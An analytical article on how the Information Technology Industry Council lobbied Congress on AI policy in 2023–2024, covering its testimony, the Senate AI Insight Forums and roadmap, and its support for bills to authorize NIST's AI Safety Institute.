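# The Information Technology Industry Council and AI legislation in Congress, 2023–2024

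## What ITI is and what it asked of Congress in 2023

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington trade association that represents large technology companies before governments. It dates from 1916, and its members make hardware, software, semiconductors and network equipment or run internet and cloud services. Technology Magazine's *Information Technology Industry Council (ITI)* (2026) names Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel as members. In 2023 and 2024, while Congress was deciding whether to write general rules for artificial intelligence (AI), ITI's staff testified at hearings, answered senators' questions in writing and took positions on particular bills.

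ITI works by consensus. In a September 2025 letter to the leaders of both chambers, ITI (2025) counted 80 member companies and said the letter gave their collective opinion, not the position of any one member. A chipmaker, a cloud provider and a company that trains AI models have different interests in, say, who pays when a model does harm, so the positions they can all accept will probably be general. The membership also leans toward big firms. Rob Strayer, ITI's executive vice president of policy in 2023, acknowledged this in a written answer in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's official record of a 2023 hearing. He added that members rely on startups as partners and on small businesses as customers.

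Jason Oxman has led ITI since 2019. He succeeded Dean Garfield and came from the Electronic Transactions Association, another trade group (Bryant, 2019, *ITI chooses another tech association leader as CEO*).

ITI is easy to confuse with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit think tank founded in 2006 and supported by corporations, foundations and individuals. ITIF publishes policy research rather than negotiating a common position among member companies. Oxman sits on ITIF's board, according to a biography from Nasscom, India's technology trade association, but the two groups took different positions on AI disclosure for the 2023 hearing. ITIF analyst Hodan Omaar submitted a statement opposing rules that simply require AI systems to identify themselves, because a label might defeat the purpose of a lifelike customer-service agent. ITI told the same senators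 that companies should disclose an AI system that deals directly with users.

A trade association can reach Congress in several ways. A committee may invite it to testify, and members then question its witness in public and send further questions afterwards. It can write letters, alone or with allies. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) announced one such joint letter, from July 2024. It can endorse a bill, which lets the sponsors cite its support. Senators can also invite it to submit a written statement for a closed meeting, as they did for one of the AI Insight Forums in autumn 2023 (Oxman, 2023, *Written Statement of Jason Oxman*). It can also talk privately with congressional staff, but those talks don't produce documents like these.

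The 118th Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025, with a Democratic Senate and a Republican House. It opened only weeks after ChatGPT's release, and some of the early ideas for regulating AI were sweeping. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, witnesses urged a licensing regime and members called for a new federal agency, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023). Mitchell (2023) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that in June Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, argued for a new regulator, while Majority Leader Chuck Schumer offered a plan for the Senate's work on AI. In its two main appearances that year, both after these early proposals, ITI instead favored using existing laws and agencies.

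### The NIST framework

ITI's preferred starting point was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but does not regulate, published it in January 2023. ITI had helped shape the framework and, in comments on the second draft, repeated its earlier calls for a separate "Respond" function to deal with incidents and contingencies. NIST kept its four functions of govern, map, measure and manage.

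In April 2023 Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of a Senate Commerce subcommittee, wrote to the industry to ask how companies were using the framework. ITI replied on 1 June, describing its members' practices. TechNet, another technology trade group, sent a similar reply and proposed the framework as a model for policy. Hickenlooper later said the responses showed that the framework was helping companies build accountability and fairness into their products, which is a generous reading, since companies and their associations were reporting on themselves.

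ITI also wanted the White House to explore writing the voluntary framework into federal contracts, which would make it nearly mandatory for any company selling to the government. ITI was comfortable with that kind of pressure but much warier of a general statute.

### A test for new law

Strayer testified before Hickenlooper's subcommittee on 12 September 2023. *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (Strayer 2023) set out four pillars for AI policy: innovation and investment, public trust, security and privacy, and global engagement. He concentrated on the first two. On investment, he cited an estimate that the cost of computing for AI training falls by 70 percent a year. He reasoned that developers with cheap computing and open-source models could leave any country with stifling rules, but he gave no example of one that had.

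The testimony centered on a test for new legislation. Lawmakers would first identify a risk in a specific use of AI, since many uses harm nobody. They would then review which statutes and agencies already deal with that risk, which Strayer called a gap analysis. Congress would write new law only for a specific harm that existing law covered badly or not at all. Before adopting any requirement, it would also check whether international standards could support it. Strayer pointed to a management standard for AI that an international committee was then drafting, and argued that rules would not work without agreed ways to measure and evaluate models.

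He also listed the law that he thought relevant already:

| Existing law | AI problem that Strayer matched to it |
|---|---|
| Copyright Act of 1976 | Copyrighted works in training data; rights in AI output |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceptive or abusive practices, including AI-enabled misrepresentation |
| Product liability (common law) | Physical injury from products that contain AI |
| First Amendment case law; Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act | AI-generated content and free expression |
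| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related laws | Bias and discrimination |
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act and other sector privacy laws | Privacy harms, including inaccurate data |

The laws in the table apply to AI in quite different ways. Title VII forbids employment discrimination, so it plainly covers an employer that relies on a biased hiring tool. Copyright law applies to training data too, but in 2023 the courts had not settled whether training on protected works infringes. The First Amendment and Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, mostly limit what governments and plaintiffs can do about content. The table shows which law a dispute would fall under, but it is a poor guide to whether the injured person would win.

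Strayer did admit one "undeniable regulatory gap", the absence of a general federal privacy law. ITI wanted a law that would preempt (displace) state privacy laws. He asked Congress to keep it separate from AI rules, and ITI had already complained that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act combined the two.

### Does a gap analysis find the gaps?

The law already forbids a bank to discriminate against loan applicants, whether a clerk or an AI program screens them. A separate AI statute, with its own definition of discrimination and its own regulator, could hold the bank to two standards for the same decision without protecting applicants any better. Strayer worried that layering rules in this way would create conflicts and slow people down. Omaar, for ITIF, argued more generally that if a decision carries a high risk of harm, it should not matter whether an algorithm or a person makes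 it.

Some senators already largely agreed with ITI. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, told the hearing that every concern about AI should face the same "litmus test" of whether existing law addresses it. He thought existing law would address the vast majority. Ted Cruz, the full committee's senior Republican, named the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Civil Rights Act as laws that already apply, and urged his colleagues to "pause before we regulate".

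A law can cover a harm and still be hard to enforce. A rejected applicant needs a reason to suspect discrimination and a way to prove it, and an opaque system may offer neither. Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, worried at the hearing that a machine-learning system could absorb a discriminatory practice and apply it for years without anyone realizing it. Matching harms to statutes would reveal no legal gap in such a case, because the discrimination is already illegal even if the applicant lacks the evidence to prove it.

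One remedy is to make companies examine their systems and record what they find. Victoria Espinel, who ran BSA | The Software Alliance, the trade association for business software, asked for such a requirement. She told members of the Senate Commerce Committee that the NIST framework was not sufficient. She wanted legislation to require impact assessments and risk management programs wherever AI makes consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or a public benefit. Nine days later, three Democrats, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, announced a bill to regulate AI in critical decisions about housing, employment and education (press release, *Booker, Wyden, Clarke Introduce Bicameral Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Vote Smart, 2023).

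ITI did not object to impact assessments themselves but had reservations about making them mandatory, at least before technical standards for measuring bias had matured. When Senator Peter Welch asked about biased diagnostic tools in medicine, Strayer answered that ITI's members already conduct assessments throughout development and use. ITI's concern has some merit. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in a letter for the record that auditors have no clear metrics for algorithms and that many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them. But if nobody can yet measure bias consistently, the voluntary assessments that ITI offered as reassurance have the same weakness.

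Strayer would accept a new law where existing law is "insufficient", and a law that nobody can enforce is surely insufficient. However, his list takes no account of enforcement, and he set no deadline for the review. He also stated in a written answer to Hickenlooper that several agencies already had sufficient authority to carry out AI policy, so he had given much of the conclusion before the analysis began.

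Relying on existing law also means letting agencies use it. Strayer's list relied on the Federal Trade Commission Act to deal with deceptive uses of AI. Cruz asked for faithful enforcement of current law, but in the same statement he called the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI "a clear abuse of authority" and said that such policing of AI would need new authority from Congress. Young, who was friendlier to the agencies, concluded that they would need much more expertise to apply old statutes to new threats. The gap-analysis test is a sensible guard against prohibiting the same thing twice, but as ITI presented it, the test was not well designed to find cases where the law already prohibits something and there is no way to detect violations.

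### Conditions on transparency rules

Strayer was more accommodating on transparency, the hearing's official subject. He accepted that companies should disclose an AI system when it plays a significant role in a decision or deals directly with users. The disclosure should be in plain language and include the system's known limitations. He said this duty should fall on the deployer, the company that puts the system into use, and that the developer, the company that built it, should not forbid disclosure in its terms of sale. Requirements should increase with risk and suit their audience, since a regulator and a shopper need different information. Strayer cited model cards, short documents that describe a model's features and limits, as an example of what companies already do.

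Strayer took a narrower position in his written answers after the hearing. Asked whether consumers should know they are talking to a generative AI system, he said yes, for systems with "the potential to materially deceive or influence a user's decision-making". Under that wording, a company could leave a harmless chatbot unlabeled even if the chatbot deals directly with users.

Strayer was firmest on source code, which he said no transparency rule should force a company to reveal. Publishing it could expose trade secrets and help attackers manipulate a system. These are good reasons not to publish source code, but weaker reasons to stop a regulator from inspecting it confidentially. ITI opposed such inspection too. Strayer told Cruz that giving market surveillance authorities access to source code could significantly impede innovation.

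### Lang on the executive order

President Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. ITI next testified on 14 November, when Courtney Lang, its vice president for trust, data and technology policy, appeared before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee. At the hearing, Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, applauded the order, while Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the full committee, complained that it was not "market-driven", according to Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee’s Communications and Technology Subcommittee Holds Hearing* (2023).

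ITI's position was somewhere between theirs. In *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang*, Lang (2023) welcomed the order's reliance on agencies that know their own sectors, its use of the NIST framework and its pilot of a national research computing resource. The CREATE AI Act, which ITI supported, would also advance that resource. She had doubts about making developers of the largest models and owners of big computing clusters report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. She wanted to know who in the Commerce Department would collect the information, why, and how the department would protect company secrets.

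She also questioned the order's test for these models, which for the time being was whether their training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Lang wrote that it was not clear to ITI that "compute power is necessarily an indicator of risk", and asked the department to specify the risks it had in mind. A small model that screens job applicants can do plenty of harm, and better training methods can produce equally capable models with less computing. But officials can count operations before anyone has used a model, and more computing has generally produced more capable models. A rough measure may be good enough for a rule that only requires reporting.

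This reflects a disagreement about the source of risk, which ITI located mainly in how AI is used. Strayer had told Cruz that the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation, should burden a foundation model (a general model on which others build products) only when someone puts it to a high-risk use. Lang likewise opposed labeling whole sectors high-risk, and proposed that in critical infrastructure only AI components with safety functions should count as high-risk. Yet she also wrote that developers often cannot foresee how others will use a model, and that they are the best placed to manage "model-level risks". If some risks come from the model itself, rules based on use will address them late. Her criticism is a stronger argument against the particular criterion than against duties on developers.

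Lang asked Congress not to mandate one technique for marking AI-generated content over another while the methods were still changing. The main candidates were watermarks, which are signals embedded in an image or recording, and provenance metadata, a signed record of how a file came about. Several ITI members belonged to C2PA, a consortium that develops standards for provenance metadata. In September Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University had urged the Senate Commerce Committee to require watermarks on AI images and video, and a tool to detect them, but not on text, which he considered a research problem. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS expected any effective system to combine metadata with watermarks or other signals, which supports Lang's caution about a single method. Congress could still require companies to mark AI content and let them choose the method. Lang did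 not propose that, and recommended more research and better public education in digital literacy.

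## The High Impact AI forum and the Senate roadmap

Between Strayer's hearing in September 2023 and Lang's in November, ITI's president, Jason Oxman, took part in one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. Majority Leader Schumer had promised the forums in June, saying that traditional committee hearings were not sufficient for AI. He hosted them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The series began on 13 September and ended with two meetings on 6 December (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*).

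All nine meetings were closed to the public. At the first, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other prominent guests met with more than 65 senators, who could not ask questions. Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands, but this did not settle what the role should be. Later forums dealt with innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security. The more than 150 experts who took part could talk more freely than at a hearing, but the public had to rely on their written statements and what they told reporters afterwards.

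Oxman attended the forum on high-impact uses on the afternoon of 1 November. (Robert Atkinson, president of the similarly named ITIF, had attended the workforce forum that morning.) The official list has 16 participants. Seven worked for companies, including Google, Capital One, the online lender Upstart and the facial recognition firm Clearview AI. ITI was the only trade association represented. The others included Cathy O'Neil, who runs a firm that audits algorithms, Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The list names Alvin Velazquez as the representative of the Service Employees International Union, but Miller names Janelle Jones.

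Sixteen people had two hours, split evenly between risks and opportunities. Several of them told Miller's publication, Tech Policy Press, that Clearview's chief executive spoke for a notable share of that time. Miller does not report any remarks by Oxman, so Oxman's written statement is the best evidence of what ITI contributed.

### Which uses should a law cover?

Oxman (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, repeated Strayer's request for a gap analysis and discussed the scope of any new law in more detail. He too wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, because a law that labeled a whole sector high-risk would also cover uses such as a hospital program that orders bed linen.

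His baseline definition of high-impact AI was broad. It covered uses in which a system's decision could "cause harm or materially impact an individual's access to goods and services", along with other matters that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights. Decisions about loans, jobs and housing would presumably qualify. But "cause harm" has no threshold of severity, and almost any product can cause some harm. "Significant risk" may limit the whole definition or only its last part, and a court would have to decide which.

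For critical infrastructure, Oxman proposed a much narrower definition of high-risk AI, which Lang repeated two weeks later. It would cover only AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Federal policy treats entire sectors as critical, including finance and health care, and he worried that a rule built on existing statutes would make everything in those sectors high-risk. His wording closely follows the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as does his reason for covering these systems, that a failure could endanger lives on a large scale. He did not propose equivalents of the binding duties that the Commission's proposal attached to the definition, such as an assessment before a system went on the market.

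In a footnote, Oxman advised Congress to legislate on "risk" rather than "impact", to match international legislation that was nearly finished. He didn't name that legislation, but the EU AI Act fits the description. Shared terms would be convenient for companies that sell in both markets. The choice of word could also change who is covered, because risk normally depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. A lender could argue that a very accurate screening system is low-risk, even though an applicant it wrongly rejects loses just as much as one wrongly rejected by a less accurate system.

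Oxman gave two examples of existing oversight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices for safety and effectiveness before release, and manufacturers must track them afterwards. In banking, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risks of models. The FDA is an awkward example for ITI because it relies on review before release, and Oxman did not propose such review for any other use.

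FDA review also leaves out much hospital software. Oxman credited AI with helping to "optimize staffing". Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United, who had attended the workforce forum that morning, wrote on social media that hospitals were using AI, including staffing platforms, to deskill and automate nurses' work. FDA review would not settle that dispute, because a staffing program is not a medical device.

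### Developers and deployers

Oxman's last recommendation was to divide duties between the developer of a foundation model and its deployer. The developer chooses the training data and the tests, so it knows the model's capabilities and limits best. The deployer decides what the model is for and often deals directly with the consumer. It can therefore judge the risks of a particular use, if the developer has given it the necessary information. Oxman mentioned that some people call the deployer a "provider", a word that the EU's legislation uses for the company that develops a system.

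Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model that another firm built. Under Oxman's division of responsibilities, the developer would document the model's training data, tests and known weaknesses, such as poor results for applicants with short credit histories. The bank would decide whether the model was fit for lending, test it on its own applicants, set the score needed for approval and monitor refusals. Strayer had already said that the deployer was responsible for telling people about the AI. Under existing law, the bank must also avoid discrimination and give rejected applicants its reasons.

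Suppose the system rejects too many qualified applicants from one neighborhood. If the developer had warned about short credit histories and the bank ignored the warning, the bank is mainly at fault. If the developer knew about the weakness and left it out of the documentation, the bank could hardly have managed the risk. Blame is harder to assign when neither knew, perhaps because the developer never tested the model for lending and the bank assumed it had.

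Oxman's statement doesn't settle that case. He wrote that deployers will often require documentation from developers, but he didn't say whether the law should require developers to supply it, or who should compensate the applicant. SR 11-7 is guidance for banks, so it would not bind the developer. Another company might also adapt a foundation model for credit scoring and sell the result to the bank. That company would not have built the foundation model and would not decide on the loans.

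Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described a similar chain of companies after the privacy and liability forum a week later. He said that most participants would hold liable whoever was best placed to take reasonable steps to avoid the harm. Oxman's division follows much the same principle, which seems right as a starting point. But in the bank example, each company could plausibly say that the other was better placed.

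### Does the system work at all?

Narayanan raised a problem that a gap analysis might miss. He told Tech Policy Press that some AI products, such as automated video analysis of job candidates, don't appear to work for anyone. An employer whose software rejected people more or less at random might break no discrimination law, but good candidates would still lose jobs. Narayanan proposed mandatory transparency about how well such tools perform, and he wanted policymakers to consider minimum performance requirements for especially consequential decisions. These measures would subject hiring tools to something like the effectiveness test that Oxman praised in medicine.

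Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, was less comfortable than Oxman with the state of banking. She said that lending models were "not as fair as they could and should be" and that little pushed banks to look for fairer ones. SR 11-7 covers whether a bank's models are sound, which doesn't really address her concern, because a model can predict defaults well enough to protect the bank while still treating some applicants unfairly.

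Surya Mattu, who leads Princeton's Digital Witness Lab, complained that the country had no comprehensive privacy law, which Strayer had also admitted. Mattu was concerned about consent, including whether people know that a company has collected their data to train a model or that AI is making decisions about them.

### The roadmap of May 2024

On 15 May 2024 the four hosts, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap. It is a set of recommendations, not a bill, and most of them encourage Senate committees to consider or explore an issue. Its firmest figure is a target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense. The senators took that figure from an earlier federal body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and wanted emergency appropriations to raise current spending to that level. Schumer said a similar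 amount could go to defense, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

The table compares the roadmap with what ITI requested in Oxman's statement, in Strayer's testimony and in a later letter. In that October 2024 letter, ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) asked Congress to authorize and fund NIST's work on AI safety.

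| Subject | ITI's position | Senate roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Review it for gaps before writing new law | Committees should consider identifying gaps and legislate as needed |
| New requirements | Only for specific high-risk uses | "Case-by-case" for high-risk uses, if necessary |
| NIST | Authorization and resources for AI safety work | Funding for AI testing, the AI Safety Institute and NIST's buildings |
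| Privacy | A federal law that preempts state laws | A "strong comprehensive" federal law, with no mention of preemption |
| Basis of a risk regime | How people use the system | What the system is capable of |
| Testing before release | No proposal to require it | A framework for deciding when to require it |

The senators agreed with ITI on existing law but went further. They wrote that where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system operates, an opaque one "may be unacceptable". They also wanted any new legislation to give regulators access to information directly relevant to enforcing existing law. This addresses the enforcement problem that ITI had neglected in its gap analysis. It could also conflict with Strayer's opposition to letting authorities see source code, but the roadmap doesn't mention source code, and elsewhere the senators asked for protection of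 proprietary information.

The two sides had compatible goals for NIST. Appropriations can fund the AI Safety Institute for a year, while authorization would give it a basis in statute. ITI and its partner argued that without authorization the United States risked "letting other countries write the rules". The two sides agree less on privacy than they appear to, because a federal law that left state laws in place would give ITI's members one more set of rules to follow.

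ITI and the senators differed most clearly over the source of risk. Forum participants had suggested several ways to sort AI systems, from the amount of computing to the type of use. The senators favored a regime focused on capabilities. Such a regime could cover a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon before anyone uses the model, but it would not cover a simple credit-scoring model that unfairly denies people loans. The roadmap leaves room for Congress to adopt rules based on capabilities as well as rules based on use.

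Lang's doubts about computing thresholds fit fairly well with the senators' approach, which suggested proxy measures only where tests cannot yet measure capabilities directly. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security liked this part of the roadmap for a similar reason. She told Frazier (2024, *The Road to Regulating AI*) that she preferred rules based on specific biological capabilities to rules based on computing power.

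The senators asked committees to specify the circumstances that "would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", but did not themselves call for mandatory testing before release. In the meantime, they encouraged companies not to release systems that fall short of industry standards. ITI's 2023 statements included nothing comparable to the request to committees.

### Reception

Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected responses to the roadmap and found those from civil society "almost uniformly negative". Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums "a stalling tactic" and said industry dominated the process. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, said technology companies had played an outsized role in the roadmap and in delaying legislation.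 Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union thought the senators' acknowledgment that "some have concerns" about disparate impact was far too weak given the evidence of discrimination that civil rights groups had presented.

The attendance figures only partly support the charge that industry dominated the forums. Of the 108 people at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia, making industry the largest group but not a majority. Some meetings were less balanced, and the national security forum had only two civil society groups and one union among its 21 participants. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, complained that Clearview AI, Microsoft and Amazon got far more airtime than human rights groups. Clearview and Microsoft attended, but nobody from Amazon appears in the roadmap's list for the first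 forum or in Miller's lists for the other eight. Attendance is a crude measure because it leaves out private meetings and doesn't show whom the senators believed.

Schumer called the roadmap "balanced" and said the group had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees. He hoped they would produce bipartisan bills before the end of the year. The senators wrote that they had aimed to include unions, civil rights leaders and academics in every forum. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised them for avoiding both "AI scaremongering" and calls for a single federal AI agency. Outside the industry, Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, applauded the senators for recognizing the risks of very powerful AI, though with reservations. His organization, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on those risks.

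There is no known statement by ITI on the roadmap. BSA (2024) reposted a news item that listed BSA, TechNet and the Center for Data Innovation among the groups that welcomed the roadmap the day it was released. The center belongs to ITIF, which also published its own release, *The Senate’s AI Roadmap Sets America on the Right Course* (2024). Other associations' praise is poor evidence of what ITI thought, particularly about capability-based rules.

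### Did ITI influence the roadmap?

ITI was one of many organizations trying to shape AI policy. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted 158 organizations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022 and 460 in 2023. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gave 462 for 2024, while *AI Lobby Expands* reported more than 550 for the first half of that year. The lower figure is probably an earlier count. OpenSecrets searches disclosure forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", so an organization that raised the subject once counts as much as one that lobbied on it all year. The totals also don't show which side each organization took or whether it succeeded.

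The similarities between ITI's requests and the roadmap have other plausible explanations. Just before the first forum, Young told Bloomberg Government that the Senate group's strategy was to identify existing laws that could apply to AI and adapt them as needed (*AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*). In October 2023, before Oxman submitted his statement, the four senators introduced a bill that included a review of AI regulation in finance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) found many of its long-standing requests in the roadmap, including a legal gap analysis. ITI sent its letter on NIST five months after the senators recommended the funding.

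ITI could have influenced the senators earlier or in private. Better evidence of this than general agreement would be a request in the roadmap that only ITI had made. Oxman's definition of high-impact AI was a good candidate because the senators had an obvious use for one. They titled a chapter "High Impact Uses of AI" and wrote about "high-risk uses" within it, but defined neither term. They also recommended standards for AI in critical infrastructure without adopting Oxman's proposal to limit them to safety components.

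## The bills ITI backed and the provisions it resisted

The senators' roadmap supported funding for the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST early in 2024. ITI also wanted Congress to write the institute into law. The institute existed because of the October 2023 executive order, which a later president could cancel. In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal the order. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, considered the institute's future beyond that year somewhat uncertain unless Congress acted.

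### Two bills for one institute

Maria Cantwell introduced S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in April 2024. Her cosponsors included Schumer, Young and Rounds, three of the four hosts of the AI Insight Forums. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who led its AI task force, sponsored H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Each bill would have created a body at NIST to develop ways to test AI systems, and a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups to support it.

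Neither bill would have let the new body punish a company or demand access to a model. Under the Senate bill, a developer could volunteer a foundation model for testing by NIST and the Department of Energy. The agencies could use the national laboratories' computers, and classified facilities if necessary, to test for dangers such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks or help make a biological weapon. The developer would decide which of the information it supplied was confidential, and NIST could share that information more widely only in aggregate, without identifying details.

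The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) goes through the two bills clause by clause. These were the main differences:

| | S. 4178, as amended in committee | H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Mission | Help industry and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, security and safety, and develop voluntary standards |
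| Testing | Assess systems and support red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail); separate testbed program | Conduct evaluations, including red-teaming |
| Authorized money | No amount | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Special hires of technical experts | Up to 30, until 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
| Information from companies | Confidential material stays with NIST and the company | No federal or state body may use it to regulate the company that supplied it |
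| Expiry | Testbed program ends after seven years | Ends after six years |

The Future of Life Institute complained that even 30 people would be far too few, but the limits probably did not apply to the whole staff. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the House provision extended a power to hire experts outside the normal process. NIST could presumably have hired other people through that normal process.

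The Senate bill became weaker in committee. As Cantwell introduced it, the institute would have worked with other agencies to "perform regular benchmarking and capability evaluations" (Senate Commerce Committee, *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary*) and developed tools for tracking incidents in which AI did harm. The amended text, in the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), leaves incident tracking out of the institute's functions. Instead of performing regular evaluations, the institute would assess systems using public or voluntarily shared information and support red-teaming.

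### The July and October letters

ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led two coalition letters on the institute. They sent the first on 29 July 2024 to the leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees, two days before the Senate committee took up S. 4178. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that technology companies had endorsed S. 4178 that week, but the letter did not name any bill. The signatories asked the committees to authorize the institute and left the details to them.

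In the July letter, the groups argued that voluntary standards would reassure the many companies that were holding back from AI partly because they worried about the risks. They thought the standards would matter most to companies outside the technology industry, which could not design their own tests. They cited NIST's voluntary privacy framework as a precedent.

Some of the evidence was weak. The groups cited a survey in which small businesses named data privacy (52 percent) and uncertainty over regulation (50 percent) as barriers to using AI, but a body that writes voluntary tests would do little about either. The letter also quoted praise for the institute's work from two members of its consortium, one of which was ITI.

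By 21 October both committees had approved their bills. This time ITI and ARI wrote to the leaders of both chambers, named S. 4178 and H.R. 9497, and asked for an agreed text before the end of the year. They wanted an institute focused on research and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation" of AI systems. In July they had mentioned capability evaluations only as a subject of guidelines the institute was developing. ITI therefore now supported government testing of models before release, which Oxman had not proposed in 2023, but it still did not ask Congress to make companies submit their models.

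The July letter had 49 signers, including Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as three groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI: the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The October letter had 66 signers. The 28 new ones included Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Intel, AMD, Lockheed Martin and the trade groups TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). Eleven July signers did not sign again, including the Future of Life Institute and the Free Software Foundation. They may not have answered in time, although the Future of Life Institute was quite critical of both bills in its November comparison.

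### Why companies and safety groups agreed

The institute promised companies tests that customers would trust, from an agency that does not regulate. Companies could also join the consortium and help write the standards. Oxman argued in a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* that authorizing the institute would provide "certainty" and keep the United States from falling behind other governments.

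Eight days after the October letter, SIIA gave another reason in *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), warning that without federal action, states might pass onerous laws that would "kneecap AI innovation". Neither bill would have displaced state law, so SIIA presumably hoped that state legislators would see less need to act. ITI did not make this argument in either letter.

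The safety groups wanted the government to be able to test powerful models itself. The Future of Life Institute argued that a public testbed would avoid the conflicts of interest that arise when companies test their own products, and would have expertise that many companies lack. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called authorization the most important AI policy that Congress could pass that year. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) singled out H.R. 9497 for strong support. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists CAIP among the bill's endorsers, alongside ITI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

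The groups could agree partly because the bills did not settle what would happen after a bad test result. Suppose a developer volunteers a new model and the institute finds that it would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Under either bill, the institute could tell the developer but could not stop the release. A company might think voluntary testing had worked if the developer then fixed the model, while a safety group might see the result as evidence that Congress should make such tests compulsory.

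The House bill would have made it harder to act on that evidence. Neither the federal government nor a state could have used a company's information to regulate that company, even if the information revealed an urgent danger, so the Future of Life Institute called the provision "highly risky". There is a reasonable case for the provision, because companies will share less with a voluntary program if a regulator can use what they share against them. But the same worry applies to the Senate bill, under which the company would decide what was confidential and only NIST could see it. The Future of Life Institute mostly approved of that clause but asked for a national security exception.

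### Objections in Congress

Ted Cruz led the opposition at the Senate committee's meeting on 31 July. He said the bill would put into law a radical institute run by "White House political officials and members of big tech", according to MeriTalk. He also objected that the executive order had NIST guiding the standards other agencies would use to regulate AI, and that NIST's guidance on generative AI focused on misinformation and social bias. Cantwell answered that the institute was developing voluntary guidelines and tests. Young said that voluntary standards would support innovation while accounting for risks.

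These answers addressed the fear of regulation better than the complaint about big tech. The July letter said that nobody was better placed than "American innovators" to explain which guidelines would be practical. That is true of many technical questions, but relying on them also gives companies a large say in how they are tested. The committee's version would also have created a foundation to accept private donations for NIST. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted a stronger institute than Cruz did, feared that corporate donors might gain undue influence over it.

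The committee approved the bill by voice vote after adopting several of Cruz's amendments. Transformer reported that one would have had the president forbid federal agencies to issue guidance saying, for example, that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". MeriTalk described the amendment more narrowly, as a ban on guidance that treats one race or sex as superior or the country as fundamentally racist or sexist. On the broader reading, the amendment could have conflicted with NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, which counts fairness among the qualities of a trustworthy system. ITI had promoted that framework for two years but did not mention the amendment in the October letter.

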